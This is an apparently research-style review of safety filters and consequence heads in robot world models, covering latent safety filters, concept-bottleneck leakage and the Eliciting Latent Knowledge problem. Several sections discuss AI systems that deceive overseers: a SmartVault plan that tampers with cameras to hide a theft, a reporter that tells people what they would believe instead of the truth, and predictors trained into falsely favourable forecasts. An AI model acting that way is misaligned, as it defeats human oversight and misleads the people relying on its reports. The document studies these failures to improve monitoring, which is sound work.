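The share of safe actions refused depends on how easily the classifier can use the information it receives, as well as on how much information has been lost. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the full state of the simulation, including the block's exact position, its filter refused 0.259 of the safe actions, compared with 0.161 for the separate encoder. No latent can contain more relevant information than the full state, so the separate encoder must put the information in a form that a small classifier can use more easily. The scene pairs are better evidence about the block because only the block differs between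 the two scenes.

The overlap depends on the number of clusters used to divide the latent. With 50 clusters instead of 100, it was 0.97–1.00 for the frozen latent and 1.00 for the jointly trained one. With 200 clusters, it was 0.84–0.86 for the frozen latent and 0.78–0.81 for the jointly trained one. Which of these two designs has the higher overlap therefore changes with the number of clusters, but the separate encoder's overlap stayed at roughly half of theirs or less.

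The world model's training objective may explain why it dropped the block. The model follows a design from *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026), which trains the encoder so that another network can work out a sequence of actions from the latents before and after it. The paper proves that, in a linear system, perfect reconstruction of the actions forces the encoder to keep every direction in which actions can move the state.

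To see why, suppose an encoder drops such a direction. Then there are two action sequences that start from the same state and end in states that differ only in the dropped direction. Both sequences have the same latents before and after, so no network can perfectly reconstruct the robot's actions from them. This argument applies to the ball's position but not the block's, because no push moves the block. The block does affect the ball's motion when they collide, so training provides some incentive to keep the block's position, but evidently too little.

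The ball's measured position and velocity may have made the images even less necessary. *LEAP* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar shortcut in robots that learn from demonstrations. It trained a decoder to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions from camera features and the robot's own joint measurements. Shuffling the joint measurements between examples raised the error sharply, and shuffling the camera features raised it much less, so the decoder had learned to rely mainly on the measurements. In the maze, a head can likewise predict many wall collisions from position and velocity alone, and the remaining error from the block may be too small to change the encoder much.

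### Two cases where the safety signal did reach the encoder

A smaller experiment shows that joint training can preserve a safety-relevant quantity. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track and must not run off either end. They first used an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. These can be predicted exactly without knowing where the cart is, so the world model made no errors. Yet in two runs with identical latents throughout, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds.

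They then trained encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. Half of the encoders were trained jointly with a head that predicted the cart's position, with a loss weight of 10. For the others, a linear probe read the position without affecting the encoder. Over 30 matched pairs of training runs, the average error was 13.9 cm with the probe and 0.6 cm with the head.

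The worst cases were much more serious than an error of 13.9 cm, which is small on a track four metres wide. Without the head, some pairs of states had nearly the same latent even though the cart was near the centre in one and about 1.5 metres away in the other. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian estimated how much safety can vary between states that the encoder confuses, on a scale where the centre of the track scores 1 and its ends score 0. The median was 0.803 without the head and 0.032 with it.

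So a jointly trained head can preserve information that a probe recovers poorly from an ordinary latent, at least in this setting. The encoder was tiny and received the true state instead of images, the target was a continuous position instead of a yes-or-no label, and the loss weight was ten times that in the maze. Any of these differences could explain why joint training worked here but barely worked in the maze.

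Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a similar benefit with images in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They used large pretrained vision networks as encoders, and collisions generally became less frequent when training the filter could also update the encoder. But their predictor had learned to work with the old latents, so they could no longer use it after the update. If a safety signal updates the encoder but not the predictor, the warning may improve while the world model's predictions become useless. In full joint training, the predictor adapts along with the encoder.

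### Wax on a hotplate

In the maze, the camera images show the danger, but the encoder discards that information. Kim and colleagues study the harder case in which the images hardly show the danger. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the robot can't tell from its observations whether a failure is happening now, from a prediction gap, where it can recognise a failure once it has happened but can't predict it.

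Their example of an estimation gap is a robot arm that holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift the pan before the wax exceeds 72 °C. An ordinary camera reveals little about the wax's temperature, but an infrared camera measures it. The program labels a frame as unsafe when the wax's average brightness in the infrared image exceeds 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kim and colleagues trained three world models, each with a safety filter:

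| World model | Lifted the pan | F1 score of rollouts | Information about safety in the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 15% | 0.899 | 0.221 |
| Camera input, but trained to reconstruct infrared images as well | 100% | 0.943 | 0.15 |
| Camera and infrared input | 100% | 0.986 | 0.853 |

The model in the middle row learns by privileged supervision, meaning it trains on a signal that is unavailable when the robot is in use. The infrared images serve only as a target for the model's decoder, and the decoder's error flows back into the latent. *Learning with privileged information* can take other forms. In *JEPA-x* (2026), the model learns to predict future latents of both the camera images and the physical state from the history of either one.

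The camera-only filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials, and the filter with infrared supervision lifted it in all 20. That difference is much too large to be chance variation between trials, but each rate comes from one trained filter, and Kim and colleagues chose the best saved version of each. A filter could also score 100% without using any information about the pan's temperature, by always lifting the pan at once.

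The F1 scores need some care. They summarise predictions 16 steps ahead and treat "safe" as the class to find:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TS}{2\,TS+FS+FU}$$

Here $TS$ is the share of cases that the reader correctly labels safe, $FS$ is the share it wrongly labels safe, and $FU$ is the share it wrongly labels unsafe. About 90% of the test cases were safe, so a reader that always output "safe" would score $1.8/1.9=0.947$, slightly better than the 0.943 for the model with infrared supervision. The rise from 0.899 to 0.943 therefore doesn't show that this model detects more dangers.

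Infrared supervision probably helped by reducing false alarms, but Kim and colleagues give no error breakdown for the model trained with it. This inference rests on the camera-only model, which flagged about 82% of the truly unsafe cases but gave false alarms in 15% of all cases. In one example, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the robot was lifting the pan off the hotplate. If lifting appears as dangerous as waiting, the filter has no basis for choosing to lift.

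### Why the probe found no added information

It seems odd that infrared supervision changed the robot's behaviour so much when the probe recovered no more information than before. The probe's score is the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that its output removes, so 0 means the output gives no information about the label and 1 means it determines the label exactly. The fall from 0.221 to 0.15 may be noise, because the evaluation had only about four recorded trajectories, but the score certainly didn't rise as it did when an infrared camera was added.

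Both results can be true because the probe reads the encoder's output for the current image, while the filter reads a latent that also contains a memory of earlier images and actions. If the image doesn't show the temperature, no training target can make the encoder extract it. The history is more informative, since a pan that has been on the hotplate for a long time is probably hot. Infrared supervision could train the world model to store this history in its memory, and a probe on the encoder's output would miss it.

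The supervision could also improve the predictor. Suppose the wax could be at any temperature from 60 to 71 °C, and each step on the hotplate warms it by a degree while each step off cools it by a degree. Even without information about the present temperature, a model that has learned these two effects can predict that lifting is safer than waiting, but it can't predict how urgent lifting is.

The robot's behaviour fits this explanation. With an infrared camera, the filter stepped in at an average brightness of 0.695, just below the limit of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.073. With infrared supervision alone, it stepped in at 0.522 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.208. The robot always lifted the pan, but timed the lift poorly. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the benefits of better latents and better predicted dynamics. A probe on the full latent,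 before and after a rollout, would have helped separate the two.

In a simulation from the same study, a vehicle heats up inside a hot area, but the camera doesn't show that it has burnt until it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the hot area, which prevents any image of a burnt vehicle but lets the vehicle overheat.

### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A probe on the camera images scored 0.962 at detecting spills, but full and empty bottles look the same before a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

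Kim and colleagues handled this gap by calibrating the filter's threshold, much as Mootz and colleagues did in the maze. Both filters then allowed a spill in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, which is safe to pour, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. Calibration limits missed spills, but the camera-only filter then blocks many safe pours because it can't tell a full bottle from an empty one.

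Training the camera-only model to reconstruct the touch signal would probably help less than infrared supervision did with the wax. The wax's temperature depends largely on how long the pan has been on the hotplate, so the model can infer the temperature from its history. But nothing the robot has seen or done indicates whether someone filled the bottle beforehand.

### A yes-or-no label and a rich target

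The wax experiment may contain a second case where a jointly trained label wasn't enough. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues write that they sent the failure classifier's error back through the whole world model. If so, the camera-only model already had a consequence head, and its filter still lifted the pan in only 15% of trials. But another passage suggests they trained the classifier afterwards.

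The label and the infrared target came from the same camera, but the label only records whether the wax is brighter than 0.75, while the infrared image contains the brightness itself. If the label's gradient did reach the world model, one hypothesis is that a yes-or-no label discards the part of the signal from which a world model learns how a danger builds up.

Wax at 62 °C and wax at 70 °C are both labelled "safe", but their brightness is about 0.25 and 0.65. Once a head confidently outputs "safe" for both, its error is close to zero, and almost no gradient remains to push their latents apart. A decoder that draws the average brightness of 0.45 for both is wrong by 0.2 each time, so its gradient keeps pushing the model to distinguish them. The infrared target also shows the effect of lifting the pan in every recording, even when the wax never gets close to the limit.

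The cart experiment fits this hypothesis, since its head learned a continuous position. The separate encoder in the maze also fits, since it learned the brake time as well as the label. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) proposes a related loss for planning. The loss trains a world model so that a reader can recover the quantities that define success as precisely as the success criterion requires.

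Two other explanations are possible. The infrared image has about 50,000 pixels, so its error may have had far more weight in training than the error on a single label. The separate encoder kept the block even though it learned mainly from yes-or-no labels, which suggests that such labels can be sufficient when no other objective competes with them.

A rich target can also fail. Fang and colleagues point out that averaging the error over a whole scene gives little weight to a small region that matters, such as a hot spot in an infrared image.

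To test these explanations, one could train the same camera-only model separately on the label, the average temperature and the full infrared image, with loss weights that make the three gradients equally large. If graded targets matter, the average temperature should raise the lift rate nearly as much as the full image does. If only gradient size matters, the label should raise it just as much once its weight is high enough.

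## Does a jointly trained head report the model's prediction or its trainers' labels?

An infrared camera supplied the labels for the pan of wax, but many consequences can't be measured this way, so a person has to judge them from pictures. A head trained on those judgements might output what the world model predicts will happen or what a person would conclude from the pictures. The two differ when a danger isn't visible in the pictures, which is when an inspector most needs the head.

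### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, analyses this problem. Its example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The SmartVault's world model takes the camera's view and a long sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and a search picks the actions whose video looks best to them.

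Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search would choose that sequence.

The world model must have represented the tampering in some form, or it could not have predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second head, which they call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The same layers that represent the situation feed both the predicted video and the reporter.

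People can supply reliable labels only for situations they understand, such as plans from a weak AI whose attempts at tampering are obvious. At least two different reporters fit such labels perfectly. The direct translator converts the world model's estimate of where the diamond is into an answer. The human simulator infers what a person watching the predicted video would believe. Both answer that the diamond is gone if a thief visibly carries it away, but if the theft leaves no trace on the video, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe while the direct translator still answers that it is gone.

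The training data contain no case where the two differ, so the labels don't favor either. Christiano and colleagues argue that nothing in this method rules out the human simulator. They don't claim that training would find it.

Mistakes in the labels make training more likely to produce the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get ten wrong. The direct translator's answers differ from those ten labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000 and so has the lower training error.

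Small robot models can have a similar problem even when no thief is involved. Kim and colleagues' safety filter, which used only camera images, kept an overheating vehicle where no image would show the damage.

### Whether the reporter may change the world model

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether training the head also changes the world model. Their main text describes fine-tuning the model with a second head but doesn't specify which weights change. The formal problem statement, in an appendix, allows an engineer either to minimise a modified loss from the start or to train the world model first and fine-tune it afterwards. In another appendix, the reporter has its own weights and reads the latent. That design would work with a frozen world model, but the pseudocode doesn't require one.

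The problem statement limits interference by requiring the modified model's loss to stay close to the original's when nobody asks a question. But this constrains only the average loss, which can stay close even if the modified model makes a large error on a rare video, such as the one with the thief.

Christiano and colleagues discuss shared weights in a third appendix. A world model that predicts scenes with people needs a good model of how people behave, which a reporter could reuse to work out what they would say. They write that joint training makes this reuse seem "almost inevitable", and they warn that sharing weights could bias training towards imitating people.

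They still don't treat reuse as the main difficulty, because a reporter that couldn't reuse the world model's knowledge of people could learn to simulate human judgement by itself. Freezing the world model therefore removes only one way for the reporter to become a human simulator.

### What a frozen world model guarantees

If the world model is frozen, only training to predict has shaped its latents. This matters for what counts as the model's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally, but one sign they list is a feature inside the model that tracks a fact and lowers the model's error because it tracks that fact. Apart from accidents of training, a probe on frozen latents can use only features that helped the model predict.

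However, the latent also determines the predicted video, so it always contains the information a human simulator needs. A large probe could extract the video and learn to judge it as a person would. A small probe might lack the capacity for that, but it could find a feature that already represents what people believe. Christiano and colleagues raise this concern even for a single neuron, which might represent "a human thinks there is a diamond" instead of "there is a diamond".

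"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalising large reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the world model. But if the world model represents the room as atoms, specifying "diamond" in its terms could take more weights than simulating a person. Penalising slow reporters has a similar weakness, though the paper describes it as more promising.

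Joint training would weaken both penalties further, because they count only the reporter's own weights and computing time. If the reporter's gradient reaches the shared layers, those layers can learn to simulate human judgement, and the reporter only has to read the result. Both penalties would then be small, even though the shared layers and the reporter together form a human simulator.

### A feature that serves only the labels

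Joint training can also create a feature that has little to do with the world model's forecast. Suppose the predicted latent for a plan has two numbers:

$$\hat z=(f,\;0.01\,q)$$

The first, $f$, forecasts the contents of the pan, with 0 for solid, 1 for melted and 2 for burnt. The second exists because of the head's gradient, and $q$ is 1 if a person would label the outcome "overheats" and 0 otherwise. The planner wants melted contents and no overheating, so its score for a plan is the squared distance

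$$(f-1)^2+0.0001\,q^2$$

If a plan leaves the pan on the plate too long, the world model wrongly forecasts melted contents, with $f=1$, because burning is rare in the recordings. The head has a high loss weight, and its gradient has trained the predictor to set $q=1$. The head multiplies the second number by 100 and correctly outputs "overheats". The plan scores 0.0001, which is almost perfect, so the planner may well choose it. If the world model had forecast burnt contents, the score would have been 1.0001.

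The warning is accurate and useful, but it doesn't show the inspector what the planner relied on. Since $q$ is also part of the world model, the head arguably does report a prediction, but not the one that determines the choice of plan. The head's output has therefore become more accurate without being faithful to the prediction behind the plan.

The extra training targets in Tan and colleagues' pushing task had a milder effect of this kind. They made drag much easier to read from the latent but changed the forecast only slightly.

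### The case for joint training

The same gradient can also improve the forecast. Burnt food looks different in later images, so a world model that has learned which plans burn food can use this to predict those images. Making $f$ agree with $q$ then lowers the world model's own training error. In the lever experiment by Ma and colleagues, for example, the model correctly predicted both the failed pull and the reward when the reward weight was higher.

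Joint training might even help with the problem of long translations. If training on labels leads the world model to represent diamonds directly, the direct translator can be short, while the human simulator still has to model a person. The direct translator could then be the easier of the two to learn, at least for the concepts that have labels.

What the head reports depends largely on whether the consequence affects anything else the world model has to predict. Smoke and blackened food affect many later images. But if a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake, the swap may not affect any later images, so the world model gains little from connecting the head's answer to the rest of its forecast.

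Ordinary test scores can't show whether a head reports the model's prediction or its trainers' labels, because the head may be accurate either way. Cases where the world model's forecast is wrong are more informative. Suppose the pan overheated in 100 recorded trials, but the world model's rollouts, read by a separate decoder, show its contents only melting. A head that reports the forecast should be wrong in nearly all of these trials. If the head outputs "overheats" in 90 of them, it is using information that the decoded forecast lacks. The decoder may have missed or invented something, so a stronger test is to change the feature that the head reads and check whether the forecast changes too.

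A reporter's answers can vary with the latent without translating it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reviews 197 proposals for obtaining a direct translator and gives counterexamples to the main families. One family rewards a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look the same on video. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible given the video, then answers as if that situation were real.

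Checking whether the answers vary correctly requires someone who knows the truth in cases where viewers don't. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an ideally careful viewer who checks for every trick people could think of. The second kind of reporter would still miss a trick that only the AI could devise.

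### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

The SmartVault is a thought experiment. The most direct experimental comparison of training methods comes from image classifiers called concept bottleneck models. These models first output named concepts, such as "bone spurs", and then compute their final answer from those outputs alone.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of the first part, which is already fixed. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the error in the final answer also changes the concept outputs.

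The gradient therefore runs in the opposite direction from a consequence head's, where error on the named consequence changes the world model. But the experiments test a closely related question, whether an output with a human-readable name still means what the name suggests when a second objective has shaped it.

One task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten clinical concepts. The other was to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues also trained a standard model without concepts and fitted linear probes to it afterwards:

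| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird attribute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee errors are root mean square errors. Training on concept labels gave much better concept outputs than probing a model trained without them, which supports letting labels shape a representation. Joint training also looks harmless judging by the concept errors, since its errors barely differ from those of the other two methods.

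Koh and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should help if the second part of the model uses each concept output to mean the concept it is named after. On the knee task, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best. But in a jointly trained model with a concept weight of only 0.01, the true values made the final answer slightly worse, because the second part had learned to use something in the concept outputs other than the concepts.

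### How extra information gets through

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by giving the knee model one concept at a time. For the tenth concept, the error was 0.80 when the predictor received the true value, 0.79 with independent training, 0.75 with sequential training and 0.44 with joint training. The jointly trained model used a single number, supposedly one clinical sign, to grade knees about as well as Koh and colleagues' standard model, which had no concepts. Across the ten concepts, errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 with joint training and from 0.59 to 0.80 with the true values.

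Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept output carries information beyond the concept. It can happen because the output can be any number between 0 and 1. Suppose two knees both have a bone spur, and the model outputs 0.6 for the mildly arthritic one and 0.9 for the severely arthritic one. Both outputs count as "bone spur present", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the second part of the model can infer the severity from the numbers. Replacing both with the true value, 1, removes that information.

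*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the output for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify the person as male. This extra information doesn't lower the model's performance, so ordinary scores don't reveal it.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing what the predicted concept and the true concept reveal about the final label:

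$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i$ is its true value, $y$ is the final label, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about that label. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the predicted one removes 80%, the score is 0.5. A second score measures how much extra information the concept outputs carry about one another.

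Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained models on artificial images of coloured shapes. Both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the final task. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's task accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's fell to about 33%. The only reported difference in training was the concept weight, which was 0.1 for the model that stayed at 100% and 0.01 for the one that fell. So two models can both predict every concept correctly and still differ greatly in how they use those predictions.

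A higher concept weight generally reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Above a weight of about 10, the models either learned the final task poorly or leaked more again. Removing some concepts the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, because the remaining outputs had to carry the missing information. Leakage was close to zero when the researchers trained the two parts independently and rounded every concept to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised limit on the information that can pass.

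Stopping the gradient reduces leakage less reliably than rounding does. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise that reduces leakage, and the knee results support that. But Parisini and colleagues, citing *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), report that sequentially trained models can leak about as much as jointly trained ones. The decimals of a fixed concept output can still carry information, and a network fitted later can learn to use it. The disagreement may come from differences in the data and in how the models encode concepts.

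Joint training doesn't always distort concepts to improve task performance. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents with concept bottlenecks in a simulated cooking task. The jointly trained version earned about as much reward as one with a stop-gradient, so distorting the concepts apparently added little reward. Similar rewards don't rule out leakage, though.

Measurement of leakage is still at an early stage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based score, mainly on synthetic data, and found that it depends on the classifier used to estimate it. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' scores to four designs, with one training run each. The score for extra information about the final label was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two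 designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for the fourth.

The fourth design's concept outputs carry almost no extra information, so it scored near zero. This is because it predicts the label from the image and doesn't use those outputs.

The planner usually ignores a consequence head's output and compares latents instead. Koh and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which concept labels trained the shared layers through a side branch. The labels improved the main prediction, reducing bird species error from 17.5% to 16.2%. But editing a concept in the side branch can't change the final answer, because the branch's output isn't used to compute it. A low leakage score for a consequence head would therefore not show that the planner uses the head's output.

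### When the head's output becomes the goal

Training a head on labels doesn't reward it for predicting good outcomes, because its output moves towards the label, whatever the label is. Human labels can be wrong, but they don't depend on which answer would benefit the model.

The incentive changes if training rewards the model for a favourable output. Let $R$ be a head that outputs the probability of a safe outcome, and let the objective be to maximise

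$$J=R\big(P_\phi(z,a)\big)$$

Suppose $R$ is 0.3 for a plan that leaves the pan on the plate. Changing the action $a$, for instance by lifting the pan earlier, can raise $J$. Changing the predictor's weights $\phi$ so that the model forecasts a safe outcome for the original plan can raise $J$ just as well, but that plan would still burn the food.

Christiano and colleagues describe a related failure in one of their proposed penalties. Computing the penalty involves training an auxiliary world model so that people find the reporter's answers plausible given the videos that model predicts. They warn that without stricter checks, the simplest solution is a model that is certain nothing interesting will happen.

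DreamerV2, the Atari agent, avoids this problem because the part that chooses moves sends no gradient back to the world model. That part is trained to get high predicted rewards, but it can raise them only by choosing different moves. Maes and colleagues' planner also avoids the problem, because it searches over actions while the weights stay fixed.

This separation prevents the model from learning overly favorable forecasts, but a search can still find plans that the head misjudges. If the SmartVault's reporter is a human simulator and the search rejects every plan for which it reports a theft, a plan that lets the diamond be stolen but hides the theft still passes, even though the gradient never reaches the world model.

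## Which designs limit the distortion, and how can it be measured?

Training a probe does not change the world model, while the gradient from a jointly trained consequence head can change every part of it. Several designs lie in between, and each blocks only some of the ways labels can change a forecast, so an engineer still has to measure the effect of training.

### One-way attention

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a later relative of DreamerV2 that learns to play Minecraft from recordings alone. Dreamer 4's world model is a transformer, a network that represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens and uses an operation called attention to let each token take in information from the others.

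Agent tokens join the world model after it has been trained on video and actions. They carry the current task and feed the heads that predict rewards and next actions. Agent tokens can attend to all the other tokens, but no other token can attend to them. Without this rule, the model could base its forecasts on the task instead of the actions. For example, if recordings with the task "melt the contents" nearly always end well, a world model with access to the task might forecast a good ending even for a plan that burns the food.

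The rule gives an exact guarantee about the forward pass. With the weights fixed, removing the agent tokens changes no prediction. Training is another matter, as a model with one shared weight shows. Let $m=\theta o$ be a token of the world model, $\hat z=m$ its prediction and $r=vm$ the output of a head that reads the token. If the head's error is $\tfrac12(r-y)^2$, its gradient with respect to the shared weight is

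$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\tfrac12(r-y)^2=(r-y)\,v\,o$$

With $o=\theta=1$, $v=0.5$ and a label of 1, the head outputs 0.5 and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is −0.25. A step of size 0.1 moves $\theta$ to 1.025. This raises the prediction from 1 to 1.025, even though the model computes that prediction without using the head's output.

Dreamer 4 is exposed to this distortion because its second training phase adds the heads' errors to the video prediction error and uses the total to update the shared transformer. The video error discourages harmful changes but doesn't rule them out. Hansen and Wang, whose model largely follows Dreamer 4, also let the reward head's gradient train the part that makes the predictions. Hafner and colleagues tested many of Dreamer 4's design choices one after another, but not the attention rule, so they support the rule with an argument rather than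 an experiment.

The third phase freezes the transformer and trains only the heads that choose actions and estimate their value, so the forecasts can't change. Isolating the forecasts in the second phase too would require a stop-gradient wherever agent tokens attend to other tokens, and separate weights for the agent tokens, which currently pass through the same layers as the rest. These two changes would make the head a large probe.

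The choice of training data can also distort forecasts. Half of Dreamer 4's later training sequences show a task being completed, and Hafner and colleagues exclude these from the video prediction error "to avoid optimistic generations". Training a consequence head can instead make forecasts too pessimistic. If accidents make up a thousandth of the recordings but half of the head's training examples, a world model trained on the same examples will forecast far too many accidents. The remedy is again to train the world model's own objective on recordings in their natural proportions and use the accident-heavy sample only for the head.

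### Fitting the reader first

A jointly trained head that starts with random weights pushes the latents in random directions until it has learned something. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in pretrained networks adapted to new tasks. It proves that in a two-layer linear network, the lower layer changes while the head is still learning, which distorts the pretrained features and leads to large errors on unfamiliar inputs.

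Their remedy is to fit the head on frozen features first and then train the whole network. This did 1% better on familiar data and 10% better on unfamiliar data than training everything from the start. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* describes the distortion as a failure to update features that the training data don't involve. If all the labelled recordings show steel pans, training may change how the encoder represents steel pans but leave the features specific to copper pans unchanged. A reader fitted to the new features could then misread a copper pan.

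The order matters because the gradient on the latent is $(p-y)\,v$. For an overheated pan, an untrained reader might output 0.5, which pushes the latent by $0.5\,v$ in a random direction. A reader that has already learned to output 0.95 pushes it by only $0.05\,v$, in a direction somewhat related to overheating.

The same formula implies a drawback of staged training. If the latent has no information about overheating, the best linear reader ignores the latent, so $v$ is zero and the reader outputs the same probability for every pan. The gradient on the latent is then also zero, so the second stage has no signal for restoring that information. In practice, $v$ won't be exactly zero because the reader fits some chance patterns, but progress may be slow. Staged training therefore disturbs the latent least when a probe already works, but it is also least effective when the latent lacks the information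 that a consequence head is meant to add.

It also protects only the start of joint training. Once the second stage begins, the gradient can change any forecast. Kumar and colleagues also measured how accurately models predicted labels, not future states. An engineer who saves the model after the first stage at least has an unaltered version for comparison.

### Small adapters with a penalty

Another approach leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to some layers. Switching the adapters off restores the original model exactly. The training objective can also include a penalty for changes to the model's outputs.

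Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured this trade-off in language models. Their reader flags invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. They minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{read}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adapted model's word probabilities differ from the original's. It is zero when they are identical.

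Each reader's score is the probability that it ranks an invented entity above a real one. On a model with eight billion parameters, a linear probe scored 0.854. Adapters trained with a light penalty, which only required the model to keep predicting text well, scored 0.894. With the KL penalty at $\lambda=0.5$, the adapters scored 0.890, keeping about nine-tenths of that gain over the probe, and the divergence was 0.0046. A judge that compared answers preferred the adapted model to the original 52.8% of the time, so the quality of its writing hardly changed.

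Obeso and colleagues noticed that when the penalty was small, some adapted models became more likely to admit uncertainty instead of inventing an answer. That may be welcome, but it means training the detector changed the text it was supposed to check.

These scores measure accuracy and don't establish fidelity. Readers trained on one language model also worked on text written by other models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. They evidently detect something about the text that doesn't depend on the internal representations of the model that wrote it.

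For a world model, the natural penalty is the squared distance between the adapted model's rollouts and the original's. This penalty can miss a large change in one rare plan, as can the limit on average loss in Christiano and colleagues' problem statement. Where the penalty applies also matters. Obeso and colleagues' reader takes its input from a layer 95% of the way through the network, while the penalty applies to the final word probabilities, so the adapters can add information in between. In most world models, the reader and the planner use the same latent. A strong penalty on that latent would stop the head from adding any information, and a penalty on decoded images alone would allow changes that the decoder ignores but that affect the distance the planner computes. It might be better to put the reader on an inner layer of the predictor and the penalty on the predictor's final output.

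### A separate encoder as a remedy

A second encoder beside the world model protects the forecasts completely, and an engineer can retrain or replace it without changing the planner. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, it also retained information about the block, which joint training mostly failed to do.

Like any encoder, the second encoder can't recover information that the images lack. It also can't check actions far ahead. The one that Mootz and colleagues built checks the next action from the present images, but checking the tenth action of a plan would require images of a moment that hasn't happened yet. Decoding those images from the world model's latents would bring back both the decoder's errors and the information loss that the second encoder was meant to avoid.

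The filter with the separate encoder also made errors, and 6% of its episodes ended with the ball touching a wall, compared with 1% for the frozen latent and none for the jointly trained one. The other two rates are lower partly because those filters so often stopped the ball altogether. The calibration used random pushes, but a planner may favour the actions that the classifier misjudges. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension to planned actions for future work.

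A separate encoder never reads the world model's prediction, but it can still help find flaws in that prediction. If the encoder outputs "overheats" for an action and a probe on the predicted latent outputs "safe", at least one of them is wrong, and the engineer knows which plan to examine.

### A record kept alongside the agent

Some agents never compute a future state that a reader could translate. An agent trained by Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, the Q-value, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Suppose melted contents earn 1, solid contents earn 0 and burnt contents earn −1. A Q-value of 0.5 for leaving the pan on the plate could come from an even chance of melted or solid contents, or from a 75% chance of melted and a 25% chance of burnt contents.

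Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can reliably recover the expected outcomes from such values after training. Their proof uses a choice between two branches, each with a best reward of 2. Both first actions therefore have a value of 2, and the starting state's value doesn't show which branch the agent expects to take.

The proof does not cover someone who has all the Q-values and a map of where each action leads. They could follow the best actions forward and list the states they reach. But this list shows what would happen, which may differ from the experience the values were learned from. For example, Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of games. It stopped drawing cards too early, and their method showed that it had learned to expect to go over 21 more often than a simulation of the game justified.

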